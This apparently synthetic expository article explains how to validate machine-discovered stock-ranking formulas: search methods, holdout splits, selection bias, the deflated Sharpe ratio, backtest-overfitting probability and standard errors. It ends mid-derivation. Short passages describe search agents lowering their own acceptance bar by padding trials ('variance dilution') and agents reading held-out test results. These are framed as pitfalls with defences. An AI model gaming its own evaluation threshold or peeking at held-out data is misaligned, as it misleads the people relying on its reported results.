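# Validating machine-discovered predictive formulas: one holdout period or walk-forward retraining

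## Formula search, holdout periods and regimes

A discovered formula is an explicit predictive expression that a computer program chose from many candidates because it fitted past data best. Most work on such formulas comes from quantitative investment, the trading of securities by mathematical rules. In that field, a formula scores every share in a market each day to forecast which shares will do better than others. Traders call such a formula a formulaic alpha, or simply a factor. The same kind of search can work on any outcome with a long enough record, such as the course of an epidemic.

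Researchers long wrote these formulas themselves, starting from an economic idea and checking it against old prices. The investment firm WorldQuant allowed formulas of its own to be published in *101 Formulaic Alphas* (2016), where each expression is also computer code. Programs now do much of the writing. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) counted about twenty-five systems built around language-model agents that appeared in the eighteen months to mid-2026.

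A program that tries thousands of formulas on the same historical data will find some that fit it by luck. The usual safeguard is to judge the result on a holdout, which is data kept out of the search, usually the most recent part of the record.

### How a search works

*Quant 4.0* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides a search into four parts: an operand space, an operator space, a search algorithm and an evaluation criterion. Operands are the raw quantities a formula may use, such as a share's closing price or the number of shares traded that day. Operators are the calculations it may perform on them, such as adding two operands, averaging one over the last 20 days, or ranking all the shares against one another. The evaluation criterion, or fitness, is a number measuring how well a candidate formula predicted past outcomes.

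*AlphaPADI*, a search system that Jin, Shao and colleagues published in October 2026, builds formulas of up to 20 symbols from a vocabulary of only 61: six market quantities, 14 constants, five time windows and 36 operators. There are about 5 × 10^35 possible strings of 20 symbols. The grammar rules out most of them, but no program can try more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

One of the simplest formulas in that space is a share's five-day price change with the sign reversed, which *Feature Selection via the Intervened Interpolative Decomposition* (2022) gives as

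score = −(close today − close five days ago) / close five days ago

The formula is based on mean reversion, the tendency of a price that has moved sharply to come part of the way back. It gives a share a negative score after a rise and a positive one after a fall. In the AlphaPADI vocabulary the expression takes five symbols, with each operator written after its operands: close, 5, percentage change, −1, multiply. Many programs store it as a tree, with operators at the branching points and prices and constants at the tips.

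The crudest search builds formulas from symbols drawn at random. *Alpha Mining and Enhancing via Warm Start Genetic Programming for Quantitative Investment* (Ren, Qin and Li, 2024) reports a test of this method on a small data set. Of 10,000 random formulas, fewer than 3% were effective, defined as having an average correlation above 0.03 with later returns. Of another 10,000 random formulas with the same tree shape as one already known to work, more than 13% were effective.

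Genetic programming improves on random search by making new trees from the best ones found so far. It starts with a population of random trees, computes the fitness of each and keeps the best. It then makes new trees from these through mutation, which swaps one symbol for another, and crossover, which exchanges branches between two trees. The program scores the new generation and repeats the process.

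With reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to build a formula one symbol at a time, choosing symbols that lead to a high reward at the end. In *Generating Synergistic Formulaic Alpha Collections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2023), the program adds each new formula to a pool, refits the weights that combine the pool's formulas into one forecast, and rewards the network according to how well the combined forecast predicts, not according to the new formula's own fitness. If the pool exceeds its limit, the program drops the formula with the smallest weight. The reward depends on the whole pool because investors use formulas in groups, where a near-copy of an existing formula may add little.

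A language-model agent, a program in which a language model takes actions and responds to their results, can start from an idea stated in words. In *QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes a hypothesis about the market, another turns it into a formula and then into code, and a third runs the code on past data. The system then looks for the step that hurt the result most and reworks the attempt from there. In *AlphaPilot* (2026), the agent revises its pool of formulas on every decision date, using a fresh summary of the market and several rounds of feedback.

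*Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these methods as versions of one loop, in which a program proposes candidate formulas, scores them, selects some and stores them. The survey writes the observed score as F̂ = F* + ε, where F* is the formula's real usefulness and ε is an error. The program can select only on the observed score, so it keeps formulas with lucky errors as well as formulas with real merit. This causes selection bias, the overstatement that arises when someone reports the best of many noisy results as if it were the only one tried.

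### From scores to a portfolio

Suppose a market has five shares, and the five-day formula has just scored them.

| Share | Change over past five days | Score | Return on the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | −4 | 0.0% |
| B | +2% | −2 | −1.0% |
| C | 0% | 0 | +1.0% |
| D | −2% | +2 | −0.5% |
| E | −4% | +4 | +0.5% |

The information coefficient (IC) for that day is the ordinary correlation between the scores and the returns that followed. Both columns average zero, so there is no need to subtract their means. The products of the paired entries add up to 3, the squares of the scores to 40 and the squares of the returns to 2.5, so the IC is 3 / √(40 × 2.5) = 0.3. The rank-IC is the correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the returns, and it is also 0.3. The two measures can differ when one share has an extreme return. If C had gained 10% instead of 1%, the IC would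 have fallen to 0.05, but the rank-IC would have stayed at 0.3 because C already had the best return of the five. The IC that researchers report for a formula is the average of these daily values over some period.

A common way to trade on the scores is to buy the top fifth of the shares and short the bottom fifth, which means selling borrowed shares to gain if they fall. This cancels out much of the market's general movement. In the example, buying E and shorting A earns 0.5% that day, before costs. The next day, the trades are updated using new prices and scores.

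The Sharpe ratio of a series of such returns is the mean return in excess of the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns, and is usually stated for a year. If the daily excess return averages 0.04% with a standard deviation of 0.8%, the daily ratio is 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives 0.79. The square root is used because, over n independent days, the mean grows by a factor of n and the standard deviation by a factor of √n.

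Real signals are far weaker than the 0.3 in the example. In a market of 500 shares, Qu and colleagues put the average daily rank-IC of a good formula at 0.02 or 0.03, with a daily standard deviation of about 0.12. If the daily values are normally distributed, such a formula has a positive rank-IC on 57% to 60% of days.

A signal that weak can still be worth having, because an investor can bet on it many times. Guo and colleagues give the standard rule, IR = IC × √breadth. IR is the information ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark, and breadth is the number of independent decisions in a year. An IC of 0.03 over 2,500 independent decisions gives an IR of 1.5. Independent decisions are hard to find, since shares in one market tend to move together.

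A formula can also predict well but lose money. The reversed five-day change belongs to a family called short-horizon reversal. Qu and colleagues found that this family had the strongest daily signal of the four they first tested on the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies. But its rankings change quickly, so a portfolio that follows them trades constantly. The researchers calculated that, at a cost of 0.15% on each purchase or sale, a reversal formula needs a daily rank-IC of 0.074 to break even, compared with 0.010 for formulas that rank cheap companies highest. A reversal portfolio rebuilt every day lost 19.6% a year. A search whose fitness is the IC alone will keep such formulas.

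### Training, validation and test data

A careful search divides historical data into training, validation and test sets. The program fits and scores candidate formulas on the training data. The validation data are for choosing among the results, such as which pool of formulas to keep and how many to put in it. The test data come last and are used only to evaluate the final choice. The sets have to run in date order, because a formula fitted on 2022 data and tested on 2020 data uses information that nobody had in 2020. A single temporal split makes this division once, with an earlier period for search and fitting and a later one for testing.

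Whether a block of data counts as a holdout depends on how it is used, not on its dates. *VST* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents, some of which may read results from the test block while they diagnose the search and send advice back into it. The paper treats this as a mild leak and adds a fourth block that no agent may access.

The results in *Feature Selection via the Intervened Interpolative Decomposition* show why formulas are tested on a holdout period. A strategy built on the ten formulas with the highest rank-IC, from a pool of 214, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.65 over the two years of Chinese market data used to choose them and 1.03 over the following year. Selection bias would produce a fall like that, but so would a change in the market between the two periods, and the two ratios are not enough to separate these causes.

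Walk-forward testing means fitting on the data up to some date, testing on the period just after it, then moving the date forward and repeating. This gives a series of test periods, each scored with a formula or set of weights derived only from earlier data.

### Regimes

A regime is a period in which the relation between predictors and outcomes is roughly stable. Markets change constantly within a regime, because the predictors can shift while their relation to the outcome holds. In a turbulent month, the range of five-day price changes might widen from ±4% to ±12%, and the scores would look very different from those in the training data. But if fallen shares still recovered the same fraction of their losses, the formula would work as before.

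The opposite case is harder to notice. Prices move by their usual amounts and the scores look ordinary, but shares that have fallen keep falling, so the formula has the wrong sign. Statisticians describe the first kind of change as a change in P(x), the distribution of the predictors, and the second as a change in P(y | x), the distribution of the outcome given the predictors.

Whether a year changes only the predictors' values or brings a new regime depends partly on what the formula contains. Suppose reversal has always been strong in turbulent markets and absent in calm ones. A calm year then changes only the predictors' values for a formula with a term for turbulence, but it is a new regime for the five-day formula, which has no such term.

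Qu and colleagues report that in the CSI 500, formulas that rank companies by value, quality or growth, all based on company accounts, lost their predictive edge after 2020. A search that ended in December 2019 could well have kept such formulas, and they could have passed a holdout covering the preceding two years. Guo and colleagues conclude from shifts like this that investors have to retrain their models periodically. The 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues goes further and writes the best formula as dependent on the date.

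### The AlphaPADI split

AlphaPADI is a good example of current practice because Jin and colleagues describe their procedure in detail. They search on data from 2016 to 2020, validate on 2021 and 2022, and test on 2023 to 2025, using the CSI 300 of large Chinese companies, the CSI 500 and the American S&P 500. The formulas predict each share's return over the next 20 trading days, and the researchers leave out dates whose 20-day outcome would cross from one period into the next. Each search method that does not rely on a language model is allowed 40,000 formula evaluations, which for genetic programming means 40 generations of 1,000 formulas. Han and colleagues use a similar split for QuantaAlpha, with 2021 for validation and 2022 to 2025 for testing.

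The validation block is used to choose the pool size (20 or 50 formulas), three other settings and the final pool itself. The four settings have 96 possible combinations. The weights that combine the formulas come from the training block alone and then stay fixed for five years. Jin and colleagues regard this as the stricter test, because fixed weights cannot compensate for decay, a lasting fall in a formula's predictive power after its discovery.

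In the test block, AlphaPADI had an average daily rank-IC of 0.066 on the CSI 300, 0.076 on the CSI 500 and 0.045 on the S&P 500. The best of nine rival methods reached 0.054, 0.060 and 0.022. These figures are for a whole pool of formulas and a 20-day return, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.02 or 0.03 of a good single formula. Qu and colleagues point out that the IC rises mechanically with the horizon because averaging returns over more days lowers the noise.

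The portfolio figures call for more caution. On the S&P 500, the paper reports an annual return of 20.6% and a Sharpe ratio of 5.84 for a portfolio that buys the top fifth of shares and shorts nothing. Under the paper's definitions, those figures imply annual volatility of only about 3.5%, whereas 15% would be ordinary for a broad share index. The rival methods' results also imply unusually low volatility, so this may not affect how the methods rank.

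Suppose every figure is right, though. A program tried up to 40,000 formulas on five years of data, the researchers used two more years to choose among the results, and the chosen pool then did well over the last three years, which had played no part in the search. What can we conclude from that good score?

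## Selection bias from searching and from reusing a holdout

A good test score is weaker evidence when luck could have produced much of it or when someone used the test data to make a choice. Luck is easiest to measure when a program searches only formulas that have no predictive value.

### The best of many worthless formulas

Suppose a program tests N formulas, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios will still differ from zero by chance. With y years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio near zero is about 1/√y, or 0.5 for four years. The measured ratios divided by this standard error behave like N draws from a standard normal distribution, and the program keeps the formula with the largest ratio.

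To find the expected size of the largest draw, start with the value that one draw in N exceeds on average, a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a draw falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For N = 1,000, a is 3.09. The chance that all 1,000 draws fall below it is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the largest usually lands somewhat higher. How much higher depends on how quickly the distribution thins out. One draw in Ne, where e ≈ 2.718, exceeds b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), which is 3.38. The largest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which peaks at a and has a mean of a + γ(b − a), where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Rearranging gives the formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014):

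expected best ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Among 1,000 formulas with no predictive power, the best is expected to have a Sharpe ratio 3.26 standard errors above zero, or about 1.6 when measured over four years.

The best score expected by luck grows slowly with the number of formulas tried. It is 1.57 standard errors for 10 formulas and 4.19 for 40,000, the number of evaluations that Jin and colleagues allowed each method that did not use a language model. A longer history reduces the standard error. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 independent strategies should expect the best to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. With 1,000 strategies, lowering the expected best to 1 would take between ten and eleven years of data.

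### Similar formulas count as fewer trials

These figures assume that every formula is an independent draw, but many candidates in a real search are near-copies. A formula that reverses the five-day price change and one that reverses the six-day change will rank shares almost identically, so testing the second adds very little chance of a lucky result. If 1,000 candidates were ten groups of 100 identical formulas, the program would have made only ten independent draws, and the expected best would be 1.57 standard errors instead of 3.26.

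Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, calculates the effective number of trials as N² / Σρ², where N is the number of candidates and the sum covers every entry in the table of correlations between their results, including each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. In the example, 100,000 entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the effective number is 1,000² / 100,000 = 10.

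In simulations with 500 worthless strategies, the best score averaged 3.26 standard errors when the strategies were independent and 1.90 when they formed ten groups of copies. Nikolopoulos ignores the sign of the score because a trader can reverse a strategy that is reliably wrong. Each independent strategy or group of copies therefore counts as two draws, and the two results match the formula for 1,000 and 20 draws, respectively.

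Language-model agents often repeat themselves when they search. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) ran 53 searches, and in each one an agent tried about 100 trading strategies. The strategies in each search amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns.

An effective number can also be too low. When Nikolopoulos gave all 500 strategies a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the effective number was 2.8, which predicts a best score of 1.34. The average best score was actually 2.56. The effective number mostly reflects what the strategies share, but the parts they do not share are still 500 separate draws, each √0.4, or 0.63, of the normal size. The largest of those draws is about 1.9.

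Turning forecasts into trades can also make similar strategies diverge. In another simulation, 1,000 highly correlated forecasts had an effective number of trials of 1.24. A rule that traded only on strong forecasts raised it to 3.34, and the best score rose from 1.82 to 2.63. When the effective number is uncertain, the raw count of trials is the safer choice because independent trials give the largest expected maximum score.

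### A holdout used once

This inflation does not carry over to data that played no part in choosing the formula. The formula is fixed once the search ends, so if it is worthless, its test score is a single draw centred on zero, however many candidates the program tried. Nikolopoulos proves this for a test period that is strictly separate from all the data used to produce the formula, including the data used to prepare inputs and tune settings.

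A simulation confirms this. Each run generated 2,520 days of random returns, picked the best of N worthless strategies on one part of the data, and scored the winner on a separate part. The table gives average absolute scores over 1,000 runs, in standard errors.

| Strategies tried | Winner's score on search data | Winner's score on separate data | Winners that looked significant on search data |
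|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The average absolute value of a standard normal draw is 0.80, so the scores on separate data are what a single worthless strategy would get. The 40,000 evaluations in the AlphaPADI study therefore do not inflate the scores for 2023 to 2025, if Jin and colleagues settled every choice before looking at those years. The scores for 2021 and 2022 do have selection bias, because they used those two years to choose among 96 combinations of settings.

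Bailey and colleagues argue that a holdout cannot show whether a backtest, a simulation of past trading, is trustworthy, because the method does not account for the number of trials behind the chosen strategy. This criticism is wrong about the test score itself if the researcher uses the holdout only once. But the size and quality of the search still affect how much to believe a strategy that passes.

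Suppose that one in 100 of the formulas that reach the test has a real edge, and that the test passes 80% of real formulas and 5% of worthless ones. Out of 10,000 formulas, 80 real ones and 495 worthless ones would pass, so only 14% of the passes would be real. If half of the formulas had a real edge, the figure would be 94% with the same pass rates.

A clean holdout test can also miss a real formula. Nikolopoulos planted patterns in ten years of simulated returns and held out the last 40% for testing. The test detected one moderate pattern 64% of the time when it appeared after any daily move larger than one standard deviation. When the pattern appeared only after moves larger than three standard deviations, the test detected it 5.6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected for a worthless strategy.

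### Reusing the holdout

The protection disappears once someone uses the test scores to choose. This can happen without any intent to cheat.

If a researcher tests 20 finalists from a search on the holdout and reports the best, that is a second search with N = 20, run on the test data. If the finalists are worthless and independent, the expected best is 1.90 standard errors above zero, or a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 over four years and 1.1 over three. The chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The researcher should either pick one finalist on the validation data and test only that one on the holdout, or report the winner as the best of 20 and compare its Sharpe ratio with that expected best instead of zero.

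A reader who adopts whichever of AlphaPADI and its nine rivals has the best test score is also selecting on the test data, as is a program that judges every candidate on held-out data. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a trading platform whose genetic algorithm rates settings by their average performance on held-out blocks. They point out that the best of hundreds or thousands of such averages is still inflated.

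Rerunning the search after a bad test creates the same problem across successive attempts. A researcher might change the operators or rewrite the agent's instructions, then search again. The test data have then influenced the search, even if they never enter the fitness calculation, because the test result prompted the rerun. If every formula is worthless and the reruns are independent, the chance of at least one pass at the 5% level exceeds one half by the 14th attempt. The researcher may also notice which ideas did badly in the test years and steer the next search away from them.

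Gençay mentions two methods that limit how much repeated tests reveal about the test data. The reusable holdout keeps test data valid when an analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The Ladder, a method for competition leaderboards, reports improvements only in coarse steps, so a competitor learns less from each submission.

Reuse is hardest to track when many papers share a test period. Different teams test on the same recent years of the same share indices, and successful results are more likely to be published. Even if every team used its holdout exactly once, nobody would know the total number of tests. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, give the standard calculation that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. They leave open whether analysts should be penalized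 for one another's tests, and question whether anyone can analyze the data without already knowing some financial history.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, raise a similar problem for individual researchers. Those with experience remember roughly how markets behaved in the holdout years and may unintentionally design for them. One safeguard is to wait for new data. In another 2014 paper, the same researchers praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

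### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

Another approach is to correct the score on the search data for the size of the search. The best-known correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). Gençay's *What survives honest evaluation?* (August 2026) is a well-documented example.

In Gençay's system, the language model GPT-4.1 composed 100 trading strategies, 99 of them valid, from an approved list of features and rules, following hints such as momentum or reversal. The strategies traded the 200 most active shares among 453 large American companies, with realistic trading costs included. GPT-4.1 received results only for the design period, 2017 to 2021, and Gençay held out 2022 to 2025. The system logged every evaluation, 102 in total. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, accounting for unusual trading volume,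 and updated its rankings once a month. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts.

The first step in deflating that 1.69 is to estimate the best ratio that luck alone would produce:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

The bracketed term is the expected best from before. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, so √V is their standard deviation. With 102 trials, the bracketed term is 2.54. Gençay's bar, SR₀, was 1.21, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.48. The Sharpe ratios of independent worthless strategies would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 over five years, so most of the variation among these strategies could have been noise.

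The second step measures how far the winner stands above the bar:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + (g₄ − 1) SR² / 4)]

Both ratios are per period, T is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness and g₄ their kurtosis. The square root in the denominator allows for more uncertainty when extreme returns are common, especially extreme losses. For daily returns that are close to normal, the square root is almost 1, and the calculation reduces to the gap between the annual ratios divided by the standard error. That gives (1.69 − 1.21) / 0.45 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) is 0.86, the value Gençay reports. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.21 would score below 1.69 in about 86% of five-year periods. The usual requirement is 95%, so the tested strategy failed. Without the correction for the search, the result would have been above 99.9%.

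The DSR treats the trials as independent draws from the same distribution and needs a complete count of them. That count can decide whether a formula passes. If the 102 trials had been equivalent to only eight independent ones, in line with Gençay's later measurements, the same spread would give a threshold of about 0.70 and a DSR of 0.99, which is a clear pass. Santoni and colleagues use an effective number of trials in their version. They also note that the DSR allows for skewness and kurtosis but not for day-to-day correlation in returns.

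A search program can lower the DSR bar by adding average strategies, because the bar depends on the spread of the trials' scores. Suppose a search has made 100 trials and then adds 100 strategies whose scores all equal the average. The expected best rises from 2.53 to 2.77 units of spread, but the spread shrinks by 30%, so the bar falls by about 23%. Gençay calls this variance dilution in the November 2026 paper on agents that apply the DSR bar during their own search. The proposed defences are a minimum value for the spread and a bar that cannot fall. Of the 37 searches that applied such a bar, 36 ended without accepting a strategy, while all 16 searches without one reported a winner. In every group, the confidence interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio included zero.

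A further difficulty is that most formula searches record information coefficients, not Sharpe ratios. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) therefore replaces V with the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio. With 545 logged trials and only 139 test days, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its portfolios came near it.

Strict tests also reject real formulas. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured how often this happens in simulations with 40 candidate strategies, five of which had a real edge. A strategy had to pass four tests, including a DSR of at least 0.95. When the edge was weak, with an average t-statistic of 1.44 in the training data, picking the best candidate without the tests led to a worthless strategy 24% of the time. The four tests accepted no worthless strategies, but they accepted any strategy in only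 4.7% of runs. When the edge was about twice as strong, picking the best candidate led to a worthless strategy 1% of the time, and the tests still rejected every candidate in 40% of runs.

Zheng also found that the DSR has to use returns in excess of the market's. On raw returns, even a real signal with a t-statistic of 4 failed the tests, because the market's movements obscured it. On excess returns, the signal passed in 98% of runs.

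### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is a measure of the selection process, where the DSR is a measure of the winner. It is the probability that the strategy with the best results in one part of the data will rank in the bottom half of the candidates in another part. Bailey and colleagues estimate it with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), which needs only the daily profits and losses of every trial. Combinatorial purged cross-validation, despite its similar name, is a different method. CSCV works as follows:

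1. Put the results in a table with one row per day and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16.
3. Join eight of the blocks, and find the column with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
4. Rank that column against the others in the remaining eight blocks, with N for the best and 1 for the worst. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get ω, and compute λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the column ranks below the median.
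5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16. The PBO is the share of cases in which λ is zero or less.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrate the method on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, holding period, loss limit and trade direction. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and a PBO of 55%, so choosing it was no better than picking a version at random. They then generated new prices with a real pattern in the first five days of each month. The best version's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

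The method requires every strategy that the researcher seriously tried. Leaving out failures makes the PBO too low, and so does adding strategies that are certain to fail. In guided searches, such as genetic programming and most language-model agents, earlier results steer later attempts. For these searches, Bailey and colleagues say the columns should hold only the final result of each completed search. A single run would then supply just one column, so a researcher would need many complete runs to estimate the PBO.

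CSCV also makes little use of time order. Bailey and colleagues say that it preserves the dependence between results over time, but Koshiyama and Firoozye reply that this cannot be wholly true, because the method rearranges the blocks. They also object that many of the test halves share blocks, which makes the results highly correlated. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the method can account for a change in the market only if the change happened within the data. They also warn against using the PBO as the target of a search, since the search would then overfit to the PBO.

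The evidence that such measures predict real results is thin. Santoni and colleagues, who are connected with the trading platform Minerva, combine the DSR, the PBO and three other tests into a score from 0 to 100. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without in 98.9% of pairs, and the DSR alone did so in 98.8%. They also ran a test, specified in advance, on unseen market data and found a correlation of 0.013 between the score and later performance, which is not significant. They note that few strategies in that test had any edge left to detect.

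### What happened in the held-out years

The 102-trial search by Gençay's agent had a PBO of only 0.01, which made the selection process look excellent. But the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 in 2022–2025, and it earned 4.7% over those four years, against 40.8% for holding all the shares equally. The PBO did not reveal this weakness because it depends only on ranks. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could rank near the top and still be almost worthless. The DSR of 0.86 was a better warning.

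In the same experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy had a design Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and a DSR of 0.18. It lost 29% in the held-out years.

Gençay also ran the GPT-4.1 search five more times with a smaller budget of 18 trials. All five winners belonged to the same family of strategies, which trade when prices break out of their usual range. They earned between 26% and 33% in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed deflation (DSR 0.15 to 0.29).

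These two results can both be right. The DSR uses only the design period, so a good holdout cannot raise it. The held-out Sharpe ratios need no deflation, since the agent never saw those years, but they are little more than one standard error above zero. An equal-weighted portfolio of all the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same period. The five runs are also weaker confirmation than five independent runs would be, because three of them produced nearly identical strategies.

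A second set of tests used 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with 2007 to 2016 for design and 2017 to 2025 held out. One entry, a portfolio with random weights, earned 23% over the nine held-out years. Its Sharpe ratio was −0.57 in the design period and 0.55 in the held-out period, and its DSR was below 0.001. An S&P 500 index fund returned 249% over the same nine years, so the random portfolio's profit is not evidence of skill. The agent's best strategy lost 21%. This time a PBO of 0.80 had indicated the failure before the held-out period began.

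Gençay also tested leakage, which means giving a strategy information that it could not have had at the time, by building a strategy from a feature that contained the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out years. It had a DSR of 1.00 and passed the PBO test. Neither a holdout nor deflation can catch such an error, because the strategy has the same illegitimate information in both periods. Gençay guarded against this by keeping any such feature off the list the agent could choose from.

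Nikolopoulos proposes a check that can find leaks after the fact. The researcher runs the whole procedure, from preparing the data to placing the trades, on artificial returns with no predictable pattern. Any consistent profit in the held-out part must come from a fault in the procedure. Nikolopoulos uses five kinds of artificial data, including one in which recorded prices bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes. A program that gets its timing wrong by one step can turn that bounce into a profit that no real trader could earn.

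## What a single test period can show

Suppose a formula came from a fair search, no future information leaked into it, and the researcher scored it on the holdout only once. Luck in the search then doesn't inflate the score, but luck in the holdout years can still push it up or down.

### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from y years of returns has a standard error of about 1/√y. This follows from the standard error of a mean, which is σ/√n for n independent monthly returns with standard deviation σ. The Sharpe ratio divides the mean by σ, so the monthly ratio has a standard error of about 1/√n. Annualizing multiplies the ratio and its error by √12, and n equals 12y, so the annual standard error is about √12 / √(12y) = 1/√y.

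Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived a fuller formula for the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. For independent, normally distributed returns, it is √((1 + SR²/2) / n), where SR is the ratio per period and n is the number of periods. The SR²/2 term accounts for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation of returns and rarely matters. For an annual ratio of 0.6 estimated from monthly returns, it raises the standard error by less than 1%.

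Using daily instead of monthly returns does not make the estimate of the annualized Sharpe ratio more precise. Three years contain 36 months or about 756 trading days. The standard error is 0.167 for the monthly ratio and 0.036 for the daily ratio, but both are 0.58 when annualized. Daily returns give a better estimate of volatility, but the precision of the estimated mean depends on the number of years covered.

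The t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio divided by its standard error, or SR × √y for y years of data. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)² = 11.1 years of data to have an expected t-statistic of 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. Gençay makes the same calculation to explain why none of the moderately good strategies in the experiments passed on four years of held-out data. Even with eleven years, the measured t-statistic of such a strategy will fall below 2 about half the time.

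| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected t-statistic of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of a t-statistic above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes in using the Sharpe ratio, including ignoring a test's power and the minimum length of record it needs.

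Gençay's tests on exchange-traded funds had nine held-out years, which is enough to confirm a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. One entry was a momentum rule, among the best-documented kinds of rule in finance, that held each fund while its price was trending upwards and otherwise stayed out. It returned 55% over the nine years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.13 to 1.24, included zero. The portfolio with random weights did slightly better, at 0.55. The S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.85, and its interval, from 0.24 to 1.53, excluded zero.

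Strategies with very high Sharpe ratios need much less time. A firm that makes thousands of nearly independent trades a day might have a ratio of 5, and its returns would reach a t-statistic of 2 in about two months.

All these figures assume that each return is independent of the one before. If good months tend to follow good months, annual volatility is more than √12 times monthly volatility. Lo found that ignoring this can overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous month's, and the correlation decays geometrically, the overstatement is about 32%. A strategy with an apparent ratio of 0.6 would then need about 21 years of data instead of eleven. López de Prado and colleagues give an approximation for the ratio's uncertainty when returns are serially correlated and non-normal.

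### Measuring prediction instead of profit

A formula's predictive power is easier to confirm than its profit, because trading costs reduce the mean return without changing the noise. For a formula that is good by Qu and colleagues' measure, with an average daily rank-IC of 0.025 and a daily standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the average over 756 independent days is 0.12/√756 = 0.0044. The average would then be almost six standard errors above zero. About 92 days would be enough for an expected t-statistic of 2.

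The daily values are not independent when a formula predicts returns over a horizon longer than a day. AlphaPADI's formulas predict 20-day returns, so the outcomes for consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days. Its three test years contain only about 38 separate 20-day periods. If the 20-day rank-IC also has a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the average is about 0.02. AlphaPADI's 0.066 on the CSI 300 would still be more than three standard errors above zero. Its lead of 0.012 over the best rival would be harder to confirm, though comparing the two methods day by day would remove some of their shared noise.

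Jin and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 5.84 for AlphaPADI on the S&P 500. That is about ten standard errors above zero, so chance in the holdout years cannot explain it. Any remaining doubt is about how they calculated the portfolio's returns, or whether 2023 to 2025 was typical of the years to come.

### Regimes within the holdout

Standard errors like these describe the noise in a formula's returns when its true mean return never changes. If the mean differs between market regimes, a holdout that falls inside one regime measures the formula's performance only in that regime, and adding more months from the same regime doesn't show how the formula would perform in others.

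A simple model separates these two sources of uncertainty. Let μ be the formula's long-run mean monthly return. Each regime has its own mean, μ + u, where u is an independent draw with variance τ². Each month's return also has noise with variance σ². If the holdout has n months spread equally over m regimes, its average return is μ plus the average of m values of u and the average of n noise terms. The variances of independent terms add up, so

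variance of the average return = τ²/m + σ²/n

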